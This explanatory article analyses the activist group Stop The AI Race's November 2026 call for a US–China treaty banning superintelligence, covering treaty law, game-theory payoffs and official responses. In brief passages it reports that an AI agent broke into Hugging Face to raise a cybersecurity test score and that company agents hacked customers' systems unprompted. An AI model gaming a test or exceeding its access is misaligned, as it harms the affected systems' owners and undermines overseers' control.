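# Stop The AI Race's demand for a US–China AI treaty at the November 2026 Trump–Xi meeting

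## Background: the protest group, the summit and the key terms

Stop The AI Race is a protest group, active mainly in San Francisco, that opposes the competition between companies and between countries to build more capable artificial intelligence. On 14 November 2026 it rallied outside the headquarters of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. The two presidents met five days later. Whether they agreed to the protesters' demand depends partly on definitions, because "superintelligence" had gained a second, official meaning in Washington that autumn, and some forms of agreement between governments are not binding.

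Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, in southern China, during the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, and another was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

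### Michaël Trazzi and Stop The AI Race

The group's founder, Michaël Trazzi, is a filmmaker and former AI researcher, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). He turned to street protest after a hunger strike. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Days later Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* (2025), Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter and called on DeepMind's management, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Neither company responded, according to UnHerd, but the strikes did get press coverage.

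Trazzi then made a 22-minute documentary about the strike. He announced it in January 2026 in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026) and said the protest had won support from employees inside DeepMind. An earlier documentary of his covered SB-1047, a California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. *One year of PauseAI UK* records that the film was screened in the British Parliament in October 2025.

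By March 2026 the phrase in the January title had become the name of a group that was organising a march. Its marches have kept much the same format since. Trazzi announces a date online a few days ahead, with a sign-up link and a timetable, and the marchers walk between AI companies' offices, holding rallies along the way. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) gives the route for 21 March as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The posts also show how much the group relies on other organisations. The March coalition included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades; the Berkeley professor Will Fithian; and David Krueger of the group Evitable. Trazzi counted 13 groups for the July march. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from "our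 conspiracy", a joking reference to the AI safety community, and half from the kind of groups that fight data centres.

A coalition like that draws crowds of uneven size. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported hundreds of people at the July march. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen on the morning of Thursday 17 September, less than two days after Trazzi posted the call. The November rally drew about 150, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek news story that draws on Agence France-Presse. The protesters addressed company chiefs in spring and summer, San Francisco's city government in September, and only later Trump and Xi.

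Trazzi's stated reason has been steadier. In March he told reporters, in remarks published by Futurism, that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could put humanity at risk of extinction. He also said that the heads of the AI companies themselves say the risk is real.

People easily confuse the group with two older ones. PauseAI is the larger and more cautious of the two. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces PauseAI's name to an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, now its largest single funder. PauseAI describes itself as a community of volunteers and local groups coordinated by a nonprofit. According to its *Theory of Change*, it wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It rules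 out breaking the law.

Stop AI exists because some people in PauseAI disagreed with that last rule. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner launched it in 2024 after a quarrel over civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman. A Stop AI press release (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder. Members have blocked OpenAI's offices, and one told Democracy Now! about serving a sentence for blocking the doors. In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices over threats from a person linked to Stop AI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the group denounced him and said it had alerted the authorities and the AI companies. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent and that it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025.

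Stop The AI Race is separate from these groups but has ties to them. People from PauseAI belonged to its March coalition, and Hunter's July photographs show a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner in front of OpenAI. Stop AI and Reichstadter also took part in the March protest. Trazzi's group seems closer to PauseAI in its methods, since it publishes its routes in advance and focuses on turnout. Its ties to Stop AI are mostly personal and go back to the hunger strikes.

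### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

The protesters use "superintelligence" roughly as researchers do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, used it to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at chess. According to Skai.gr, the November protesters mean AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, which leaves open how many abilities, and whose. Under either definition, the ban would apply to a class of very powerful systems and not to most existing software.

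The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" differently, as a new name for artificial intelligence. After the Washington meeting in September, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported on 26 September. Three days later Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to adopt the new term. The order did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'..." (November 2026). That definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. A film recommender fits that description, so the administration's term "super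 intelligence", or SI, includes it.

The White House uses "super intelligence" broadly enough to include customer-service chatbots, while a marcher outside OpenAI would take it to mean machines that outthink humanity. If a headline read "Trump and Xi reach agreement on super intelligence", the marcher might see a victory even if the deal covered only chatbots. In print, the space in "super intelligence" is often the only clue to which meaning the writer intends, and in speech there is no clue.

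### From a remark to a treaty

The term "agreement" is nearly as ambiguous. Journalists use it for anything from a friendly remark to a ratified arms-control pact, and these differ in who has promised what to whom.

A remark to the press is the weakest form of commitment. If a president tells reporters after a meeting that the two sides agree on AI, that ordinarily binds neither side legally. There are exceptions. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop nuclear testing in the atmosphere, because the court found that France had intended to commit itself. Such a statement must contain a clear promise, there must be evidence that the state intended to be bound, and it binds only the state that made it.

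A readout, one government's published account of a meeting, is a little firmer. Officials draft and clear it, but the other side has not approved it. It doesn't bind anyone either, but it serves as evidence, which is much stronger when the other government's readout matches. After Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments' readouts included the statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence for the "super intelligence" wording is weaker. The White House claimed that both leaders had adopted the term, but Beijing still calls the new US–China talks on AI the AI Dialogue, while Washington calls them the SI Dialogue.

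In a joint statement, the two governments agree on a single text. Neither can later say that the other misreported the conversation, and a government that goes back on the text loses some credibility, but the statement usually creates no legal duty. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the founding document of modern US–China relations, is a joint statement, and parts of it set out the two sides' conflicting positions next to each other. A joint statement can therefore record a disagreement as well as a commitment, and readers can tell which only from the wording.

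An executive agreement is normally the least formal kind of deal between states that is legally binding. It is a written agreement that the president concludes without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers and others on authority from Congress. They differ from executive orders, which are instructions from the president to the US government and bind no other country. Under international law, an executive agreement is a treaty and binds both parties as fully as any other. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard statement of the rules, counts any written agreement between states that is governed by international law as a treaty, whatever its title. If Trump and Xi had signed a binding ban in this form, it would arguably have met the protesters' demand for a treaty.

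A later US president can easily abandon an executive agreement. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump took the country out, Biden took it back in, and Trump took it out again.

American lawyers reserve the word "treaty" for the strongest form of international agreement, set out in Article II of the Constitution. The president's negotiators agree a text, and the president or a representative signs it. The president then sends it to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour (67 if all 100 attend). The Senate's consent, which often comes with conditions, allows the president to ratify the treaty but does not require it. A ban on superintelligence would need votes from both parties to pass. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides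 on ratification, and it would be unlikely to resist a text that Xi had personally endorsed.

Signing a treaty does not by itself bring it into force. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has never ratified it, and it is still not in force. In the meantime, a country that has signed has only a limited duty to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

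Even a ratified treaty binds states, not companies. A ban would apply to OpenAI, or to a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, only through domestic law. In the United States, that would very likely require an act of Congress in addition to ratification, because American courts cannot enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law implementing them.

All of this takes years, but the demand is for two presidents to *negotiate* a treaty, and they can agree to start negotiating in any of the weaker forms. On 1 July 1968 Lyndon Johnson announced that Washington and Moscow had agreed to open talks on limiting nuclear missiles. The talks began in November 1969. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents on the same day: a treaty restricting missile defences, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, an executive agreement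 that both houses of Congress backed.

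## What the protesters asked Trump and Xi to agree

A correspondent for Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, watched the rally outside OpenAI on Saturday 14 November, and Skai.gr published the agency's account in Greek the next morning. The slogans here are translated from the Greek, so the protesters' original wording may have been a little different.

The crowd of about 150 chanted for brakes and a slower pace, and against an AI race and a war of robots. One placard said that nobody wins a race towards a cliff, and another called AI a weapon of mass destruction. Trazzi told the crowd he was afraid that American and Chinese companies would soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone there, including him. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, told AFP that the protesters were addressing both governments because a company or country that slows down alone gives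 its rival the lead.

The crowd's robot-war chant was about weapons, which are a separate issue from a treaty on superintelligence. A drone can pick its own targets without anything close to superhuman intelligence, so the United States and China could ban superintelligence completely and still fight each other with the AI they have now. OpenAI had already drawn protests about AI weapons. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes an improvised protest of about three dozen people outside OpenAI after its dealings with the military became news.

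What the protesters wanted from the two leaders was more specific: they asked them to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence.

### Opening talks or concluding a ban

The protesters' call to "negotiate" a ban could mean that they wanted the two governments to open talks or to conclude a binding agreement. Trump and Xi could have agreed to open talks in an hour in Shenzhen, but a binding agreement would have needed negotiators and much more time.

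AFP's account, at least in its Greek version, has some support for both readings. The sentence that sets out the demand uses the verb "negotiate", but the opening sentence has the protesters calling for the *conclusion* of a treaty between Washington and Beijing, with the noun that Greek uses for entering into a contract. That noun is weak evidence, since a reporter or translator may have chosen it without much thought.

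The two sentences also differ on what the treaty would do. In the opening one it would halt the race to develop AI, and in the later one it would ban superintelligence. Two countries could ban superintelligence and still race to build the best system short of it, or they could slow the race by limiting chips or spending without banning superintelligence. The later sentence is the better guide to the demand because it is more exact and specifies what the leaders were supposed to do.

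Other campaigns have been clearer about which of the two they want. When PauseAI DC announced an earlier demonstration in Washington, the *DC March for an AI Treaty*, it demanded that the State Department begin negotiations for an international AI treaty. That is the weak reading, and American diplomats could have met it, at least formally, by opening talks. The organisers of the *March to Stop Superintelligence* call for an international treaty to ban the technology. Their campaign, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, shares its name with a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They believe that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die, so the start of talks is worth very little to them if companies keep building during the negotiations.

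Trazzi's group took its verb from the first kind of campaign and its object from the second.

The weak reading is more natural for the Shenzhen meeting itself, because nobody who called for a finished ban less than a week beforehand could have expected to get one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took more than two years of formal negotiation, and governments had been arguing about nuclear testing since the 1950s. But Trazzi was talking about a danger in the near future, and a decade of talks would do nothing about it. The protesters most likely wanted negotiations to open in November and to result in a ban.

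International law treats negotiating and concluding the negotiations as separate obligations. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the parties promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that they must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion, which the nuclear powers have not done. Governments can also agree to negotiate and then barely start. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. It held a few weeks of talks in 1998 but has never produced the treaty.

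Even on the weak reading, the talks must aim at a binding treaty that bans superintelligence. Officials could discuss the risks of AI in the SI Dialogue for years without negotiating one. A promise to negotiate about "super intelligence" in Washington's sense would not be enough either. A single sentence in a joint statement would be enough if it committed both governments to start work on a treaty prohibiting superintelligence as the protesters mean it.

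### The "March for an AI Treaty" and its longer list

A notice on Indybay, a Bay Area news site where anyone can post, announced a "March for an AI Treaty" in six cities on the same day. The march's organisers had a longer list of demands, which included an end to making AI smarter, to building data centres and to military use of AI.

There is little evidence that this was the programme of the OpenAI rally, although the date and the word "treaty" match. It is unclear who wrote the list, or whether the gathering outside OpenAI counted as one of the six marches. The name is little help in identifying the author, because PauseAI DC had used nearly the same one before, and several other groups want something similar. Rufo Guerreschi runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. He has pitched a treaty as Trump's chance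 to succeed where Harry Truman failed, and he counts PauseAI Global among the coalition's ten member organisations. Stop AI has proposed that governments permanently ban smarter-than-human AI.

There is no sign that Trazzi's group endorsed the list, and doing so would have been out of character. The group advertised its spring and summer marches as having "one demand", and that narrow focus drew people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The writer Robin Sloan (2026) explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he went because he admired the elegance of the demand, and that he would not have joined a march organised around the diffuse idea that AI is bad. He probably would not have marched for a list that runs from data centres to the military either.

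The items are also poorly suited to a US–China treaty. "Stop making AI smarter" comes closest to the rally's demand but goes much further. A ban on superintelligence would still allow better translation programs and better tools for reading X-rays, while a halt to all improvement would block both. Washington and Beijing could agree to such a halt for their own developers, but they could not impose it on a French company such as Mistral unless France joined.

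Data centres are even harder to address by treaty. The two governments could limit the very large ones that companies use to train AI models, and such limits might be part of a superintelligence ban. But data centres also run email, hospital records and bank payments, and much of the opposition to them is about water, electricity bills and noise. In the United States, county boards and state utility regulators handle those disputes. A treaty might override some of their decisions, but it would not settle whether a town's aquifer can support another data centre, or stop construction in India or the Gulf states.

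A treaty between two countries could not end the military use of AI, because many other armies use it. The US and China could each give up particular uses, and their matching statements on nuclear weapons in 2024 were a small step toward that. A broader agreement would need more countries. Governments, including those of the US and China, have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a ban.

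Judging the Shenzhen meeting against the longer list would almost guarantee that it failed. The rally's own demand is a fairer test because two presidents could at least begin to fulfil it.

### From company chiefs to presidents

Eight months earlier, Trazzi's group had addressed a different demand to AI companies. In its invitation to the march of 21 March, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked supporters to demand that every chief executive publicly promise to pause frontier AI development "if every other lab does the same". The invitation named Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no government. The event page listed 189 people as having gone, but that figure counts registrations rather than attendance. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters urge AI pause as White House pushes new framework*, reported dozens at the first stop.

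The organisers based their case on the companies' own statements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been the main request of the London protest in September 2025. Amodei had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The group also said that OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing if another lab is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people. This overstates the commitment, because in the charter, which dates from 2018, OpenAI promises this only for a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and OpenAI would presumably judge which rivals qualify. The group contrasted these statements with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

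The conditional promise is clever because no company has to stop first. But if four companies each promise to pause if the other three do, all four can carry on working without breaking their word. Someone still has to set a date for them all to stop, and someone has to check that they did. Trazzi seemed to see the promise as a first stage. Once everyone had agreed to it, he told reporters in March, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI." In another version of the March invitation, Stop The AI Race mentioned independent auditors who would ensure compliance, but it did not mention them in the version with 189 registrations.

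The protesters made the same demand at the second march, but of slightly different targets. Stop The AI Race planned the march for 27 June, with Hassabis replacing Musk on the list of executives, but held it on 11 July. The marchers set off from OpenAI, and Hunter listed the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as destinations. The demand was by then worded more tightly, and Sloan recorded it as a call for each company to pause if every other major lab "in the world credibly does the same".

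The words "in the world" include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and none of the executives on the group's list could speak for them. "Credibly" brings back the problem the auditors were meant to solve. An American chief executive could have made the promise in full and then waited indefinitely for Chinese companies to do the same. Governments are better placed to address both problems because they can compel their own companies, and a treaty enters into force on a set date for everyone who has joined.

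In the call for a march it held in London with another group, Pull the Plug, PauseAI had described a public statement by the heads of the top three AI companies as the first step towards a global treaty. Trazzi's group may have reasoned the same way, though its spring and summer invitations do not mention a treaty.

In September some of the executives themselves began calling for governments to act. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described company leaders and researchers who no longer thought they could safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Less than a week later, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the United States and China to pace AI development. Neither president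 seemed interested. The executives' calls fell short of the promise the marchers had asked for, since a company can call for governments to slow AI without saying what it would do itself. But they made the old demand less forceful, because a chief executive could now reply that he agreed and that the protesters should talk to Washington.

Before turning to Washington, the group addressed San Francisco's city government. On 17 September, two days after Forlini's article, it brought that message to a small protest outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Torrez described the event more loosely, as a gathering of people who disapproved of artificial intelligence. Although city officials can create difficulties for an AI company with an office in their city, they have no say over a laboratory in Hangzhou.

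About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI on 20 October and called for a freeze on AI development, but Trazzi's group did not organise the protest. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), it was part of a walkout that the nonprofit Irreplaceable arranged across 50 American cities and college campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August and wants Congress to pass federal laws on AI. Max Blair, an organiser with Stop The AI Race, gave a speech at the protest, so the two groups were at least friendly. But the demand was Irreplaceable's, and it concerned American legislation rather than a treaty with China.

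By 14 November the group had changed both its demand and whom it was asking. In spring it had wanted a pause on frontier development, which would have stopped work on the best models of the day, whatever they could do. It now wanted a ban on superintelligence, which is narrower because it could let companies keep improving their models up to some limit. The new demand is also much more binding, because a country that joins a treaty is legally obliged to follow it, while a chief executive can withdraw a public promise with another public statement.

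## The case for a US–China treaty and the objections to it

According to Skai.gr, Davis argues for a treaty on the grounds that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China takes it. A slowdown therefore works only if everyone in the race slows at once. Congress could bind all American companies by law, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so the two governments would have to bind themselves by agreement.

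The argument needs four premises. First, whoever keeps going while a rival slows must take the lead. Second, the lead must be valuable enough that nobody will give it up voluntarily. Third, a race must be worse for both sides than joint restraint. Fourth, both sides must be likely to keep to a joint limit once they agree to one.

### Does slowing down alone mean losing?

The evidence from companies is mixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Altman slowed OpenAI's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). So companies can slow down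 a little without a law or a treaty, but this is a poor test of Davis's claim because the two rivals slowed in the same month and neither stopped.

A company that stopped for good would probably lose its place and might not make anyone much safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. If he is right, a company that drops out mostly removes itself from the field. Amodei sees this as a reason to keep building carefully, while Davis starts from much the same premise and wants a treaty.

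Between countries, the claim depends on what "the lead" means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the leader would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. If it doesn't, then falling a few months behind is tolerable and a country could slow down alone for a while, so a treaty would be less necessary.

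Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, we should assume that the country that builds it will still control it. This question supports the protesters' case, because the lead is most valuable in the scenario where the leader is most likely to lose control of the technology.

ABC News reports that the analysts it interviewed disagreed about the odds of a catastrophe, and that a top safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had hacked into customers' systems without instructions to do so, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story from 29 September. Those incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of present-day agents for a time, but much weaker evidence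 that a superintelligence would escape permanently, which is what the protesters fear.

### The race as a two-player game

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory model in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The model also fits the United States and China if each chooses between restraining its AI development and racing. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, with the American one first in each cell and the Chinese one second.

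| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 points by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The United States gets one more point by racing in either case, so it races, and China does the same because its payoffs are the same. Each ends up with 1 point, although both would have gotten 3 by holding back. Promises don't help, because a government that believes the other's promise can get 4 by breaking its own.

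The payoff of 4 is based on the assumption that a country racing alone benefits from winning. Suppose instead that there is a serious chance the country loses control of the technology, and that this lowers its payoff to 2.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, if China shows restraint, the United States does best by showing restraint too, since 3 beats 2. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by leaving it. But mutual racing is also stable, because if China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but who are each tempted to chase a hare.

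Which outcome the two countries reach depends on trust, and the amount needed can be calculated from the table. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. More generally, if a lone racer gets *T*, and *T* is below 3, then *p* has to be above 1/(4 − *T*). The United States would need to be more than two-thirds sure of China's restraint if *T* is 2.5, and more than one-third sure if *T* is 1. If *T* is 3 or above, no amount of trust is enough. So the more dangerous the two governments believe lone racing to be, the less they have to trust each other.

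Verification is nearly sufficient in the second game, because a government that can see the other restraining itself has no wish to race. In the first game, a government that sees this still gains by racing, so the treaty also needs a penalty for cheating. The simplest penalty is that the other side finds out and starts racing too, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, the average payoff from cheating is 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 from complying only when *d* is above one-third. Inspectors would also have to detect the cheating early enough for the other side to catch up.

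Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Verification is a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other.

The tables leave out third countries, which could race while the United States and China hold back. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the two, which would address this only to the extent that other countries join. The tables also treat each country as one decision-maker, though several companies in each are racing one another. A government that signed a treaty would first have to restrain its own companies, some of which are very rich and well connected.

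Disagreement about the risk may be the most serious omission. If American leaders believe the first table and Chinese leaders believe the second, the United States races whatever China does, and China, knowing this, races too, because 1 is better than 0. One unconvinced government is therefore enough to keep both racing. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares think every cell except mutual restraint ends in the same catastrophe. A government that agreed with them would have nothing to gain from racing, but it would still want a treaty to stop the other side.

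### What the company heads asked for

Some senior people at AI companies had accepted a version of Davis's argument before he made it outside OpenAI. On 28 July, staff at competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and told Axios that survival required coordination.

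The July statement was about being able to slow AI development, and on Saturday 12 September Amodei called for doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, though progress would still seem fast. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit". In a television interview about the essay, he said that at a bare minimum they should agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

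Altman had told Fortune the day before that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Forlini reports that Altman then posted in favour of a coordinated slowdown and asked the US government to help arrange it. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote. Elon Musk also said he agreed with Amodei.

None of this met the protesters' demand. A speed limit lets both countries reach superintelligence later, while a ban is meant to prevent them from reaching it. The executives and the protesters did agree that the two governments had to act together, and both governments responded to the executives within two days.

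### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump replied first, at the Irish Open in Doonbeg on Sunday 13 September. When a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that he allowed for some guardrails, without saying which, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen".

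Trump and Davis both think that a country that slows down alone loses, but they disagree about what the winner gets. Davis's fellow protesters think that winning the race may be fatal to the winner. Trump described the dangers as things that would not happen and later called the fear of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax". Someone who believes that will assign the full payoff of 4 to racing while the other country slows down, and will sensibly race.

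Trump's answer combines two objections that need different replies. One is that slowing down would hand the lead to China. That is a good objection to a slowdown by the United States alone, but a poor one to a treaty, which would slow China as well. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, made this reply in the same news story. He hoped that people in China working on the same problems would reach the same conclusion, and he thought it should then be easy to cooperate on "mutual slowing". "Easy" is optimistic, because even in the second table, two governments that both fear the technology will race if they distrust each other enough.

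Trump's other objection is his suggestion that winning the race would help deal with the risks. This has some merit for risks that come from other people, since a country with the best AI may be better at stopping cyberattacks or a terrorist with a biology model. It is less convincing for loss of control, because being first to build a system it cannot control does not protect a country from that system.

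On Monday 14 September Trump posted on Truth Social that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage and put him on speaker. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience. In the post, Trump relies on personal judgement instead of rules, which is a particular problem for a treaty with China. Chinese leaders cannot inspect an American president's judgement, and they know that he will leave office, so both sides need commitments that will last beyond the leaders who make them.

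Trump went further in his reply of 29 September, the week after Xi visited Washington. He said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Coxon's answer does not fully address this objection to joint rules. If the United States is ahead and believes it will stay ahead, it gives up more than China does by agreeing to a common limit.

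House Speaker Mike Johnson made a milder version of the same argument. On 13 September he accepted that AI needed some safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", but he did not want to lose the American edge over China. By the end of the month he had told Fox Business that the country did not need a moratorium because "we'll lose the race to China". Davis could agree with that as an objection to a purely American moratorium.

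Public opinion was more favourable to slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, which KSL reports, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Those figures suggest that a president could win domestic support for a slowdown. They are weak evidence of support for a treaty, since many people might want AI to slow down without wanting their government to sign an agreement with Xi.

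### The view from China

On the same Monday as Trump's post, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to a question about the executives' calls. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and were in nobody's interest, and he called for open and inclusive development of AI. His tone was hostile, and Forlini took the remarks as a rejection of the slowdown, but Guo did not say in them that China would refuse a joint limit. His criticism also covered confrontation and vicious competition, which a protester who wants to end the race could object to as well.

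Part of the hostility was a reaction to other points in Amodei's essay. He had warned of "grave danger" for Americans and everyone else if China took the lead, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), the ministry was objecting to the chip restrictions in particular. Beijing could see the offer as a request for both countries to slow down while the US kept limiting China's access to chips.

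The main Chinese objection is that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's letter was "self-serving editorializing" and that it conveniently came as Chinese models were closing the gap. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had voiced similar suspicion before the essay appeared. In late August it wrote that the "control" the United States proposed was an attempt to make China accept an order "partly defined by American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* adds that Chinese officials worried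 that the United States could turn Anthropic's Mythos model against their country, and asked why the company denied China access to it for ordinary purposes.

The second table shows why the objection has force. Suppose Chinese leaders value mutual restraint at 2 instead of 3, because it would hold their country in second place. They also value racing while the United States restrains itself at 2. They would then gain nothing from restraint even if they were certain that the United States would restrain itself too, and they would lose if it didn't. Only better terms, not better inspections, can fix that.

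The protesters' proposed ban on superintelligence should be easier for Beijing to accept than Amodei's speed limit. If both countries obey the same speed limit, the gap between them stays roughly the same. Under a ban, the leading country has to stop short of superintelligence, and the other can catch up. Much of this advantage would disappear if the United States kept its chip restrictions and China could not reach that point for years. The chance for China to catch up would also make a ban harder to accept for Trump, who says he wants to keep the lead.

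Chinese leaders have not dismissed the risk as Trump has. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. The disagreement is more about speed. On 3 December, two weeks after the Shenzhen meeting, International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported that Chinese AI researchers were resisting calls for a slowdown and preferred targeted safeguards. The headline quoted the view that "development is paramount".

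Targeted safeguards are a serious alternative to a ban. They address particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and let the rest of the technology advance, which matters more to a country that is trying to catch up. They can work well against known misuses, but they will not satisfy people who fear a system intelligent enough to get around its own safeguards and want to stop before building it.

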